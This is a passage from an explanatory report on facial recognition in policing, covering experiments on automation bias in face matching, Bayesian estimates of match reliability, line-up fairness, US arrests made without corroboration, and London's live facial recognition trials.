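Random labels help isolate bias, but they imitate modern software poorly. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people a much better aid. In five experiments, members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84, usually with a computer's verdict beside each pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The researchers based the verdicts on a real neural network but added errors, because the network had made none on these pictures. They told participants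 to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

| Aid's accuracy alone | Version of the aid | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity value | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy disclosed | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
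| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy disclosed | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy not disclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate aid improved people's performance, but no group did as well as its aid would have done alone. In the first row, people made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the aid made two. At least 12 of their mistakes must therefore have been on pairs the aid got right. These people made more mistakes by relying on the aid too little than by relying on it too much.

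Participants still followed some of the aid's errors. In the first experiment, accuracy on different-person pairs fell by 15 percentage points when the aid wrongly labelled them as the same person, compared with 3 points on those pairs in a group without an aid. The estimate is rough because it comes from only two pairs.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to be more accurate than the aid when it made errors only on easy pairs of faces. At least 89% of people judged each of those pairs correctly on their own, so they should have been able to overrule the aid's errors and follow it on the rest. But accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the aid was wrong, and the group as a whole was less accurate than the aid. So an incorrect answer from the aid can lead people to misjudge a pair that they would probably have judged correctly without help.

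The poor aid, which was right only 54.8% of the time, did not make people less accurate on average, even when they did not know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can roughly gauge an aid's accuracy and do not follow it uncritically. But average accuracy does not establish that, because an aid that is right about half the time helps people who rely on it about as much as it harms them. If each of the aid's answers moved accuracy by ten percentage points, up when right and down when wrong, accuracy would rise by only about one point overall. Howard and colleagues' random labels also left overall accuracy almost unchanged while clearly biasing people's answers.

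Trust affects how much people gain from the aid. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reanalysed 101 of Carragher and Hancock's participants. Those who said afterwards that they would choose a computer's help over a person's had gained 12.9 percentage points from the aid, compared with 5.6 for those who preferred a person. A good experience with the aid might have caused the preference, so the researchers ran a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate aid, and also asked about trust beforehand. People who trusted the aid more again gained more, though on average they still did worse than the aid alone. A few people reached 100% accuracy, so a person can follow such a system's good advice and catch all its errors.

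More trust is useful when the aid is nearly always right, but it made Fysh and Bindemann's students more likely to be misled by wrong labels. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used the real decisions of a highly accurate system and found that it helped people notice mismatches when these were rare, but could also bias their judgements.

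Police searches differ from Carragher and Hancock's experiments in how often the computer is wrong. If the person police are looking for is not in the database and the system has no minimum similarity score, every candidate it returns is wrong. In such a search, the reluctance to follow the computer that lowered participants' scores in the experiments would protect innocent people.

### Similarity scores on a candidate list

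The experiment closest to a police search is Stewart and Kukucka's (2025) *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited American adults online, told them the study compared two facial recognition programs, and analysed the answers of 149. Each participant acted as a face examiner in two simulated searches, one with similarity scores and one with personal information about the candidates.

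Both probe images came from surveillance footage in real criminal investigations. The researchers found lookalikes for each probe with a reverse image search and kept the three that students rated most similar to it. Presumably, none of these candidates was the actual offender. Participants rated each candidate's likeness to the probe from 1 to 7, then picked the offender or answered "none of them".

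In the score task, the three faces appeared in random order beside "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to the faces.

| Score shown | Average likeness rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People gave higher likeness ratings to faces with higher scores but did not pick them more often. Of all participants, 110 (74%) picked someone, and the shares are percentages of those 110. That 74% is a worrying error rate, but the scores may not have caused it. Nobody did the task without scores, and people often pick a wrong face from a list without any prompting, as White and colleagues found with passport photos.

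The gap between ratings and picks is odd, since people would normally pick the face they find most similar. The wording of the task may explain it. Participants had read that a higher score meant greater similarity according to the algorithm, and then rated similarity themselves. Some may have adjusted their rating toward the score without seeing the face differently or being convinced that the man was the offender.

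The order of the candidates could also explain the higher ratings, since the score of 98 always came first and 84 always came last. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on the picks. With 110 choices, each share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Two other experiments also found that scores had little effect on decisions. Participants who saw a similarity value as well as a verdict (the second row of Carragher and Hancock's table) improved slightly more than those who saw only the verdict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

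In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the layout of the Italian police's face search system, which always returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage beside each. They showed 180 people a face for five seconds and then a list of 50, and let them reopen the original picture. Each person searched ten lists, half of which did not contain the right face. Some people saw no percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them, as Italian police sometimes are. The table shows how often people picked someone when the right face was not in the list.

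| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several faces in a grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four faces in a column | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One face at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

The percentages had no significant overall effect. In the last row, wrong picks roughly doubled when percentages appeared, but each cell represents only 20 people, and the test of whether the effect of percentages depended on the layout fell short of significance (p = 0.08). Naser and colleagues nevertheless call an instruction to disregard the percentages "psychologically untenable", which is stronger than their accuracy results support. They have better evidence that the instruction changed how people worked. When the faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages reopened the original picture far more often but were no more accurate.

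A verdict may influence people more than a score because it answers the question they face, whereas with a score they must still decide what counts as high. Police rarely see scores in a form as neutral as three numbers on a list. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case recorded "a 93% match" to one named man, which is much closer to a verdict.

### Criminal records and other case information

Stewart and Kukucka's other task tested contextual bias. Participants saw three new candidates, always in the same order, but the researchers varied which personal details went with which man. One man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes and had recently been paroled, another had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime, and the third had supposedly served in the US Coast Guard.

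| Information shown | Average likeness rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

This time 84 people, or 57%, picked someone, and about 43 of them chose the man with the record. An even split would have given him 28. His likeness ratings were also higher than the Coast Guard veteran's, but the overall effect of the information on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

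If the matched person's criminal record influences an examiner's comparison, the examiner's judgement still looks like evidence from the image. A detective who knows about the record may then count it a second time. This could have happened under the NYPD's 2020 procedure, which put the background check before peer review.

About 22 people picked the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. That fits an attention check at the end, in which only 14% of all participants made fewer than two mistakes on six statements about what they had seen. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis and argue that inattention would weaken the effects. The low scores also mean that participants read the case information much less carefully than an analyst should.

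The two tasks do not prove that records bias people more than scores do, because the race of the faces also differed. The score task used only white men's faces and the record task only Black men's, and 69% of the participants were white. The record may have had more influence because people find other-race faces harder to match and difficult judgements are more open to bias. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge this problem and suggest that a story may also be more persuasive than a number. Each task used only one probe and three candidates, so other faces might have produced different results.

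The researchers expect stronger bias in real searches because these produce closer lookalikes and longer lists of candidates. On the other hand, the study's participants earned $2.65 and faced no consequences for accusing an innocent man.

### Ranked lists and working experts

The best evidence on professionals comes from fingerprint examination. Police search fingerprint databases much as they search face galleries, and examiners receive a ranked list of similar prints. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 working examiners a total of 3,680 such lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print.

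The fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print when it was near the top of the system's list, even if the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka add that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

Fingerprint examiners have some reason to look hardest at the top of a list, since the software usually puts the right print there, but the habit is dangerous when the top print is wrong. Face analysts may have the same habit, though differences between faces and fingerprints could make it weaker or stronger. The fingerprint finding also makes the order of candidates a more plausible explanation for the ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's score task.

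Contextual bias affects experts too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Other studies found that case information influenced judgements of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of incomplete bite marks more than clear ones. The mask experiments found the same pattern with verdicts on faces.

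Expertise can make people more accurate without making them less biased. Stewart and Kukucka cite only one direct comparison of forensic experts and novices, a 2019 experiment at a mock crime scene. Misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students. They also mention an argument that experts may be more vulnerable to bias because they rely more on mental shortcuts. However, professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should prevent some false matches.

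Many people who run face searches are not experts. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it. Experiments on the public may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well such users judge faces, though not to how seriously they take the task.

None of these experiments asked detectives to decide whether to arrest someone, or measured whether investigators follow a match more readily when it points to a person they already suspect. An older experiment by Charman and colleagues, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, comes a little closer. People acting as investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of the offender. They thought the likeness most resembled whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified, although the researchers had chosen that suspect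 at random. If detectives react the same way, a witness who picks the software's candidate from a line-up can make the original match look better to them.

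## How much a visual check or line-up adds to a face match

When a reviewer accepts a candidate, the detective needs to know how likely that person is to be the offender. Experiments instead measure how often reviewers accept true and false matches. Bayes' rule gives the probability the detective needs by combining how likely the candidate was to be the offender before the check with how many times more often offenders pass it than innocent people do.

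### From error rates to the chance that a match is right

Imagine 20,000 searches, and assume that the offender is in the gallery in half of them. With excellent photographs, the software might make errors at the benchmark rates for mugshots, which are 0.05% misses and 0.3% false positive identifications. It then finds the offender in 9,995 of the 10,000 searches where he is in the gallery, and names a stranger in 30 of the 10,000 where he is not. Of the 10,025 matches, 99.7% are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

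P(right | match) = (0.9995 × 0.5) / (0.9995 × 0.5 + 0.003 × 0.5) = 0.997.

The upright bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the match is right, given that the software reports one.

Now suppose police search with a poor still and no threshold, and the software ranks the offender first in 70% of the 10,000 searches where he is in the gallery. He comes first in 7,000 searches. A stranger comes first in the other 13,000, which include 3,000 where the offender ranked lower and 10,000 where he was never in the gallery. The top candidate is the offender in 35% of all 20,000 searches.

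A reviewer then compares the top candidate with the still. The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67% of true pairs and 21% of the hardest false pairs. At those rates, the reviewer accepts 4,690 of the 7,000 offenders and 2,730 of the 13,000 strangers, so 37% of the names that reach a detective belong to innocent people.

The same sum is easier with odds, which compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

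odds after = odds before × P(accepted | offender) / P(accepted | stranger).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. Here the odds before the check are 35 to 65, or 0.54. The likelihood ratio is 0.67 / 0.21, or 3.2, so the odds after the check are 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. To raise a candidate's probability from 35% to 99%, a check would need a likelihood ratio of about 180.

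Two of these inputs are guesses: how often offenders are in police galleries, and how often the software ranks them first when the still is poor. The reviewer's rates come from an experiment, but it tested untrained people on good photographs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Top candidate is right | Right after the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 63% |
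| Offender in the gallery 20% of the time | 14% | 34% |
| Offender in the gallery 80% of the time | 56% | 80% |
| Offender ranked first 30% of the time when present | 15% | 36% |
| Offender ranked first 95% of the time when present | 48% | 74% |
| Reviewer accepts only 8.5% of false matches | 35% | 81% |
| Reviewer is wrong about 10% of pairs of each kind | 35% | 83% |
| Reviewer accepts 54% of true and 37.5% of false matches | 35% | 44% |

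The 10% error rate comes from Heyer and colleagues' data, which the psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) presented in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*. It applies to the busiest professionals, who made more than 50 comparisons a day. Those who made ten or fewer were wrong 24% of the time, worse than the novices' 19%. The last row uses Merino and colleagues' results with 15 pixels between the eyes. They counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so their participants accepted at most 37.5%.

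The chance that the offender is in the gallery matters far more for a poor still than for a good photograph. If only one offender in ten were in the gallery, a match from a benchmark-quality photograph would be right 97% of the time, while a candidate from the poor still would be the offender 19% of the time, even after the reviewer accepted him.

Small changes in the miss rate hardly affect how often a match from a good search is right. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) quotes a NIST finding that top-rank misses approach 0.1% in galleries of 12 million mugshot-quality photos. That is twice the rate assumed above, but a match would still be right 99.7% of the time. The false positive rate matters much more. At 13.1%, the rate for the British police software at a threshold of 0.75, a match would be right only 88% of the time.

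The assumed 70% may be too high for surveillance footage. Bhatta and Pangelinan (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, warn that accuracy can "collapse" when police search a gallery of identity photos with a surveillance-quality picture.

In *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026) measured how different image faults affect face-matching errors. They generated synthetic faces, degraded them one fault at a time and searched for them in galleries of 167 with the open ArcFace model. Low resolution increased misses most, while turning the head had relatively little effect. False positives were most common with nearly perfect pictures and generally fell as the pictures got worse, because strangers' match scores also dropped below the threshold.

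However, Cuellar and colleagues note that earlier studies found more false positives with blurred pictures, so the result may depend on the gallery and the threshold.

### Why a second look adds less than it seems to

A person's agreement with a facial recognition match is only partly independent of the match, though investigators often treat the two as separate pieces of evidence. The software picks people who look like the offender, and people also judge by looks, so a stranger whom the software wrongly picks is more likely than other strangers to fool a person too.

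In Edakoth and colleagues' results, the volunteers' acceptance of a match had a likelihood ratio of 7.9 when the false matches had passed only the software's loosest setting, and 3.2 when they had passed the strictest. The same volunteers did the same task in both cases, but their agreement was less than half as strong as evidence when the software had selected closer lookalikes. The 63% in the example uses the lower figure, so it already allows for some of this overlap.

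Poor image quality is one reason the software and the reviewer tend to make errors in the same cases. A dark, blurred still makes the software more likely to rank a stranger first and hides the details that would let a reviewer reject the match.

The scores or criminal records on the screen may also influence a reviewer's decision to confirm a match. Stewart and Kukucka cite an article on this risk by the psychologists Bergold and Kovera, *The contribution of facial recognition technology to wrongful arrests and trauma* (2024).

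The overlap is greatest when a detective repeats the analyst's comparison with the same two pictures. A second "yes" would raise the probability from 63% to 85% if the detective's judgement were fully independent and just as accurate, but would leave it at 63% if the detective always agreed with the analyst. Nobody has measured where real detectives fall between these two cases.

### Evidence that does not depend on the face

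Fitzgerald contrasts face searches with fingerprints. A fingerprint can lead police to an innocent person, as when investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint that belonged to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. But an innocent person found through a fingerprint has no particular reason to look like the offender, so a witness who saw the offender has a good chance of rejecting him. A face search selects people because they look like the offender, so the witness is less likely to reject an innocent person found that way.

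If police start with a face match and then check fingerprints or phone records, an innocent candidate would pass the second check only if an unrelated error pointed to the same person. Suppose phone records would place 90% of offenders near the crime, but 1% of innocent candidates from a statewide gallery. A record placing the candidate there has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the probability that the candidate is the offender from 63% to over 99%.

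Location records are much weaker evidence when candidates live nearby. If 30% of innocent candidates would have been in the area anyway, the likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the probability rises only to 84%. The records are then about as useful as the reviewer's opinion, but they don't simply repeat it.

An alibi can count just as strongly in the candidate's favour. Suppose half of innocent candidates could produce a reliable work record for the time of the crime, and only 2% of offenders could fake one. If a candidate produced such a record, the probability that they were the offender would drop from 63% to about 6%. These rates are invented, but they show why one call to an employer can be more useful than having several more people look at the photo.

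Fingerprint evidence stays fully independent only if the examiner does not know about the face match.

Even when several witnesses agree, they may have picked an innocent person who resembles the culprit. Fitzgerald describes the case of Thomas Haynesworth, whom a victim wrongly identified on the street. Four more victims then picked him from line-ups. In 32% of the mistaken identification cases in the Innocence Project's database of people cleared by DNA evidence, more than one witness chose the same innocent person, according to Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023). Wrongful convictions are not a fair sample of all cases, but they show that witnesses can make the same mistake.

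### How a face search can bias a line-up

A line-up protects an innocent suspect through its fillers, the other people in it, whom police know to be innocent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers "siphon" mistaken choices away from the suspect. Suppose C is the share of witnesses who pick someone when the offender is absent, and k is the number of people in the line-up who could plausibly be the offender. If witnesses choose evenly among those k people, then

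risk to an innocent suspect = C / k.

*Some background on Lineup Fairness*, from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes a case in which every witness picks someone. The suspect's risk of being picked is then one in six if all six people in the lineup fit the witness's description, and one in two if only the suspect and one filler do.

Poor procedure can raise C or lower k. *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers* calls these two problems general impairment and suspect bias. General impairment produces more mistakes but spreads them over everyone in the line-up, while suspect bias concentrates mistakes on the suspect.

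A face search causes suspect bias even if the officer who builds the line-up tries to be fair. The candidate may be the closest lookalike among millions of people, but the officer typically chooses fillers from a much smaller set of photos. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, the closest wrong face from a gallery of 24,000 scored far higher on average than the closest wrong face from a gallery of 500. An officer would therefore struggle to find fillers among 500 mugshots that match a candidate from the larger gallery, at least by the software's measure of likeness.

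After the city's third known wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up could "taint the photo lineup", because it might present the person who looks most like the suspect (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*).

Sometimes the witness sees only the candidate's photo, with no fillers. Garvie describes a New York case in which detectives investigating a sock theft texted the "possible match" to an eyewitness. With only one photo, any mistaken "yes" identifies the candidate.

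### The line-up in the Robert Williams case

Robert Williams's lawyers asked Kovera, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, to assess the line-up that led to his arrest. She found some problems that made a mistaken choice more likely in general, and others that made Williams more likely to be the person chosen.

The security contractor, who knew the thief only from the video, kept a still from it in view while she looked at the six photographs, so she was matching faces rather than relying on memory. Matching can be hard. In a 2008 experiment by Megreya and Burton, which Kovera describes, 37.8% of people who compared a live person with ten photographs that did not include him picked someone anyway. Among people who had seen him for 30 seconds and then chose from memory, 20.5% did.

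A detective had also told the contractor that facial recognition had produced a suspect. In a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, students saw a staged act of vandalism and later viewed a line-up. When the vandal was not in the line-up, 78% of students picked someone if their instructions suggested he was there, compared with 33% if they were told he might not be. Another detective gave the contractor this warning before she chose, but Kovera cites a later study in which such a warning worked less well after an earlier hint.

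The fillers came from what one detective called "photos that we had saved". Kovera thought it highly probable that Williams looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A different detective ran the Williams line-up, but the lead detective, who knew which photo showed Williams, stayed in the room. In a 2009 experiment by Greathouse and Kovera, a witness's choice of the suspect was twice as informative when the person running the line-up did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses were no more likely to pick someone when the officer knew, but officers who knew seem to have steered them from fillers to the suspect. Neither the officers nor the witnesses noticed any extra pressure. The effect may have been smaller in the Williams case because the lead detective was not running the line-up.

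The contractor took seven minutes to choose. Kovera notes that accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds, and that none of the studies she reviewed put the best cut-off above 36 seconds. Those studies mostly tested memory, and someone carefully comparing pictures might reasonably take longer, but the contractor's slowness is no reason to trust her choice more.

Kovera wrote for one side of a lawsuit, but much of the research she relied on was published well before the 2019 line-up.

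### Whether a careful line-up still helps

An eyewitness who spoke to the offender in person and in good light may have seen details that are missing from the camera still, and can use them to reject a lookalike. If every filler in the line-up also resembles the offender, the witness can't pick out the candidate by resemblance alone and has to rely on those details. A well-built line-up could therefore provide new evidence after a face search.

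The table applies this argument to the 63% candidate. The rates of mistaken choice come from Malpass and Devine, and the assumption that witnesses pick the offender 70% of the time when he is present comes from Megreya and Burton's memory test. Neither experiment used lookalikes from a face search or a six-photo line-up, so the results are only illustrative.

| Line-up | Risk to an innocent candidate | Chance that a chosen candidate is the offender |
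|---|---|---|
| Six plausible faces, neutral instructions | 5.5% | 96% |
| Two plausible faces, neutral instructions | 16.5% | 88% |
| Only the candidate plausible, neutral instructions | 33% | 78% |
| Six plausible faces, suggestive instructions | 13% | 90% |
| Only the candidate plausible, suggestive instructions | 78% | 61% |

Under these assumptions, a witness's choice adds a lot to a face match if the line-up is fair, but nothing in the worst line-up. The figure falls slightly to 61% there because the table keeps the hit rate at 70%, although suggestive instructions probably also lead more witnesses to pick a guilty suspect. Even if every witness picked the offender when he was present, the figure would reach only 69%.

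The good result depends on finding fillers who match the offender as closely as the candidate does. In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, a study of 8,925 people, Colloff, Wade and Strange compared line-ups in which a suspect with a distinctive feature stood out with line-ups that used one of three fair methods police have for such suspects. When the suspect stood out, people picked the suspect more often and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Police can cover a distinctive mark or copy it onto the fillers, but they have no equally simple way to correct for a close overall likeness.

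Very similar fillers can also make witnesses miss a guilty suspect. That may be an acceptable trade-off, because if the hit rate fell from 70% to 50% in the fair line-up, a chosen candidate would still be the offender 94% of the time.

Police could look for fillers lower down the same candidate list, but they don't know that those people are innocent. If the software ranked the offender fifth and police used him as a filler, a witness who correctly picked him would appear to have made a mistake. To avoid this problem in the reviewer's candidate list, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding photos of similar-looking people who died before the crime. The same photos could serve as fillers.

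Fillers, the faces of people known to be innocent, also expose guessing. Kovera reports that in studies of nearly 17,000 real witnesses, almost 40% of those who picked someone picked a filler, a choice police can see is wrong. When a reviewer guesses from an ordinary candidate list, every guess produces a new suspect, and police can't tell from the result that it was a guess.

A fair line-up also cannot make a very weak match reliable. If only one offender in ten were in the gallery, a candidate the reviewer accepted would have a 19% chance of being the offender, and if a witness then picked that candidate from the best line-up in the table, the chance would rise only to 75%. Katzman (2021) argues that police should have a strong factual basis for suspecting someone before running any identification procedure, and the American Psychology-Law Society has called for the same standard. For a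 face match, this means checking location records or an alibi before showing the candidate's photo to a witness.

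## What police records and field studies show

Few American police departments keep records that would show whether detectives look for corroborating evidence before they arrest someone. Britain has better figures, but most of them are for live facial recognition, which works differently from a search with an old still image.

### Arrests without independent evidence

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) used government contracts, press reports and public records requests to identify 75 US police departments that use facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest. Records from 17 of the 40 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match.

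Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people suggested by the software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

In several cases, officers had only decided for themselves that the two faces matched or shown the suspect's photo to a witness. A department that treats a witness's choice as corroboration would dispute the Post's count. Some departments denied making arrests on a match alone but supplied no documents to support this. Others said officers can tell whether two photos show the same person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had made four such arrests, and the local prosecutor defended the arrests, saying officers must be allowed "to use common sense".

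In one report, police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In another, police wrote that the software had let them "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief. Such phrases are about as close as police paperwork gets to direct evidence of automation bias, but an officer writing for a prosecutor has other reasons to sound certain.

Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, made at least one arrest without corroborating evidence. This is a share of departments rather than arrests, so a department with one uncorroborated arrest among hundreds counts the same as one that never corroborates anything. The figure also can't be extended to the whole country. Of the 75 departments the Post identified, 15 are known to have made an uncorroborated arrest and only eight had detailed records that showed none, so the true share among the 75 could be anywhere from 20% to 89%.

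The direction of any bias in the sample is unclear. Departments that keep good records may be more careful than most, but some departments may have appeared in press reports because something had gone wrong. The sample is also small. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its software, more than a sixth of all US law enforcement agencies.

Police can arrest the right person without independent evidence. One of the four people in Florence pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the Post published. Some retellings don't separate arrests made without independent evidence from wrongful arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) says that in most cases the 15 departments also failed to gather basic information such as alibis. The Post made that criticism only of the eight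 wrongful arrests it knew about.

The survey shows that detectives in many places skip corroboration even where a written policy requires it, so the problem goes well beyond Detroit and Jacksonville.

### London's live trials

The most detailed observation of officers responding to face matches comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six from the control rooms and on the street, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

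In these trials, cameras scanned passers-by and software compared each face with a watchlist of 306 to 2,401 people. The software set off an alert when the similarity score was 0.55 or more, the threshold recommended by the manufacturer. Officers in the control room then compared the camera's picture with the watchlist photo. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who stopped the person and asked for identification or took fingerprints with a mobile scanner.

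An analyst with a candidate list has hours or days to choose among many faces but may never learn whether the choice was right. An officer responding to a live alert has one proposed match and perhaps a few seconds before the person disappears, but an identity check can show on the spot whether the match is correct. A false alert therefore usually delays an innocent person for a few minutes, whereas a false lead from an old still image can result in a warrant.

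The software produced 46 alerts in the six trials, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them.

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was right | 8 |

Officers thus judged 26 alerts credible, and an identity check confirmed only eight. Fussey and Murray call human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable".

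A rough estimate of how much the officers' judgement added assumes that every alert they rejected was false. On that assumption, the software produced 8 correct alerts and 30 false ones, excluding the four people lost in the crowd, and the officers accepted all of the correct alerts and 14 of the false ones. They were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to accept a correct alert as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / (14/30)), and their acceptance raised the chance that an alert was right from 21% to 36%. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues had a ratio of 3.2 even with the hardest false matches, although they had better pictures and no time limit.

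The officers' ratio would be even lower if some of the rejected alerts were correct, which is possible because nobody checked those people's identities. Control room staff did sometimes doubt correct matches. In one Romford trial they dismissed an alert, but a street team stopped the person anyway and found that the match was right. In Soho, officers were concluding that an age difference ruled out a match when a colleague, who had already left the van, confirmed it.

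A higher threshold might have prevented more wrong stops than the officers' judgement did. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the Soho and Romford trials, where officers completed 17 stops. All nine wrong matches scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct ones scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented all nine wrong stops, but also two correct ones. Because this threshold is chosen after seeing the results of only 17 stops, it might not separate correct matches from wrong ones as well in other trials.

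### How officers used their discretion

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the van disagreed about a match, their policy was to stop the person. Sometimes they radioed a description while still deliberating, to give the street team a head start. Each time, the team tried to stop the person, even if the control room later decided against the match.

In the last trial, street officers carried handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. The police intended the devices partly as a second check, but the street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, so the check did not prevent any mistaken stops. They often went ahead with matches the control room had not accepted. They made the decisive choice in at least five stops, of which two were right and three wrong. The devices also displayed possible matches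 that scored below the threshold.

Working conditions made careful comparison harder. In Soho, the radios and tablets failed, so an officer ran after a matched person on foot. The match was wrong, and a calmer look afterwards showed important differences between the two pictures. In Stratford, one trial produced a single alert in ten hours, and that alert led to a mistaken stop. Officers standing close to the cameras could catch people more easily, but this left staff in the control room less time to think.

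The briefings told officers that an alert was never enough by itself, but one also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third trial. Over the last four trials they rejected 16 of 37, perhaps because they had learned from experience to trust the software less. Fussey and Murray note that a study of similar trials in South Wales by Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) also found that officers improved with experience.

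The early run of acceptances looks like automation bias, but officers could also have doubted a match and decided that a brief stop was better than letting a wanted person go. That reasoning is defensible when officers can correct a mistake within minutes using a fingerprint scanner. It becomes dangerous if detectives apply it to matches from old stills and arrest someone before checking the match.

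### Fewer false alerts in recent years

Police say live facial recognition now produces far fewer errors. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that ten people set off false alerts in the same period and none was arrested. Officers did not stop four of them. Eight of the ten were Black, which is a worrying proportion, but ten cases are too few to measure the software's bias, and the proportion also depends on where police put the cameras.

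If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, about 1% of alerts were false, compared with 14 of the 22 completed stops in the earlier trials. Newer software and stricter settings could explain such an improvement. But arrests "following" a deployment don't necessarily follow a correct match. In one Soho trial, the software mistook someone for a person on the watchlist. Police arrested the person they stopped because a fingerprint check showed that person was wanted for something else.

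The choice of denominator also changes how serious the errors look. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes the commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying that more than three million faces passed the cameras in a year and set off 12 false alerts. That is about one false alert per 250,000 faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch divided by alerts instead of faces when it calculated in 2018 that 98% of British police matches were false. The rate per face is relevant to a passer-by's risk of being stopped, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the rate per alert.

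Results elsewhere vary. Police in Croydon, south London, made 173 arrests during a six-month pilot in which more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned over 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that the technology had never caused a wrongful arrest there and had produced no false alerts for several years.

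These figures can't be applied to retrospective searches, which use an old still image, often lack a threshold and never allow an identity check on the spot. Police also document retrospective searches less well than live ones. In August 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published audits of five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the forces complied with data protection rules less often for retrospective searches than for live ones. An official review found that Police Scotland lacks management information on its retrospective searches, according to Computer Weekly.

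Regulators can also lack basic facts. The ICO's deputy commissioner said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had learned only the week before that the algorithm used to search the Police National Database was biased, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Federal searches by untrained staff

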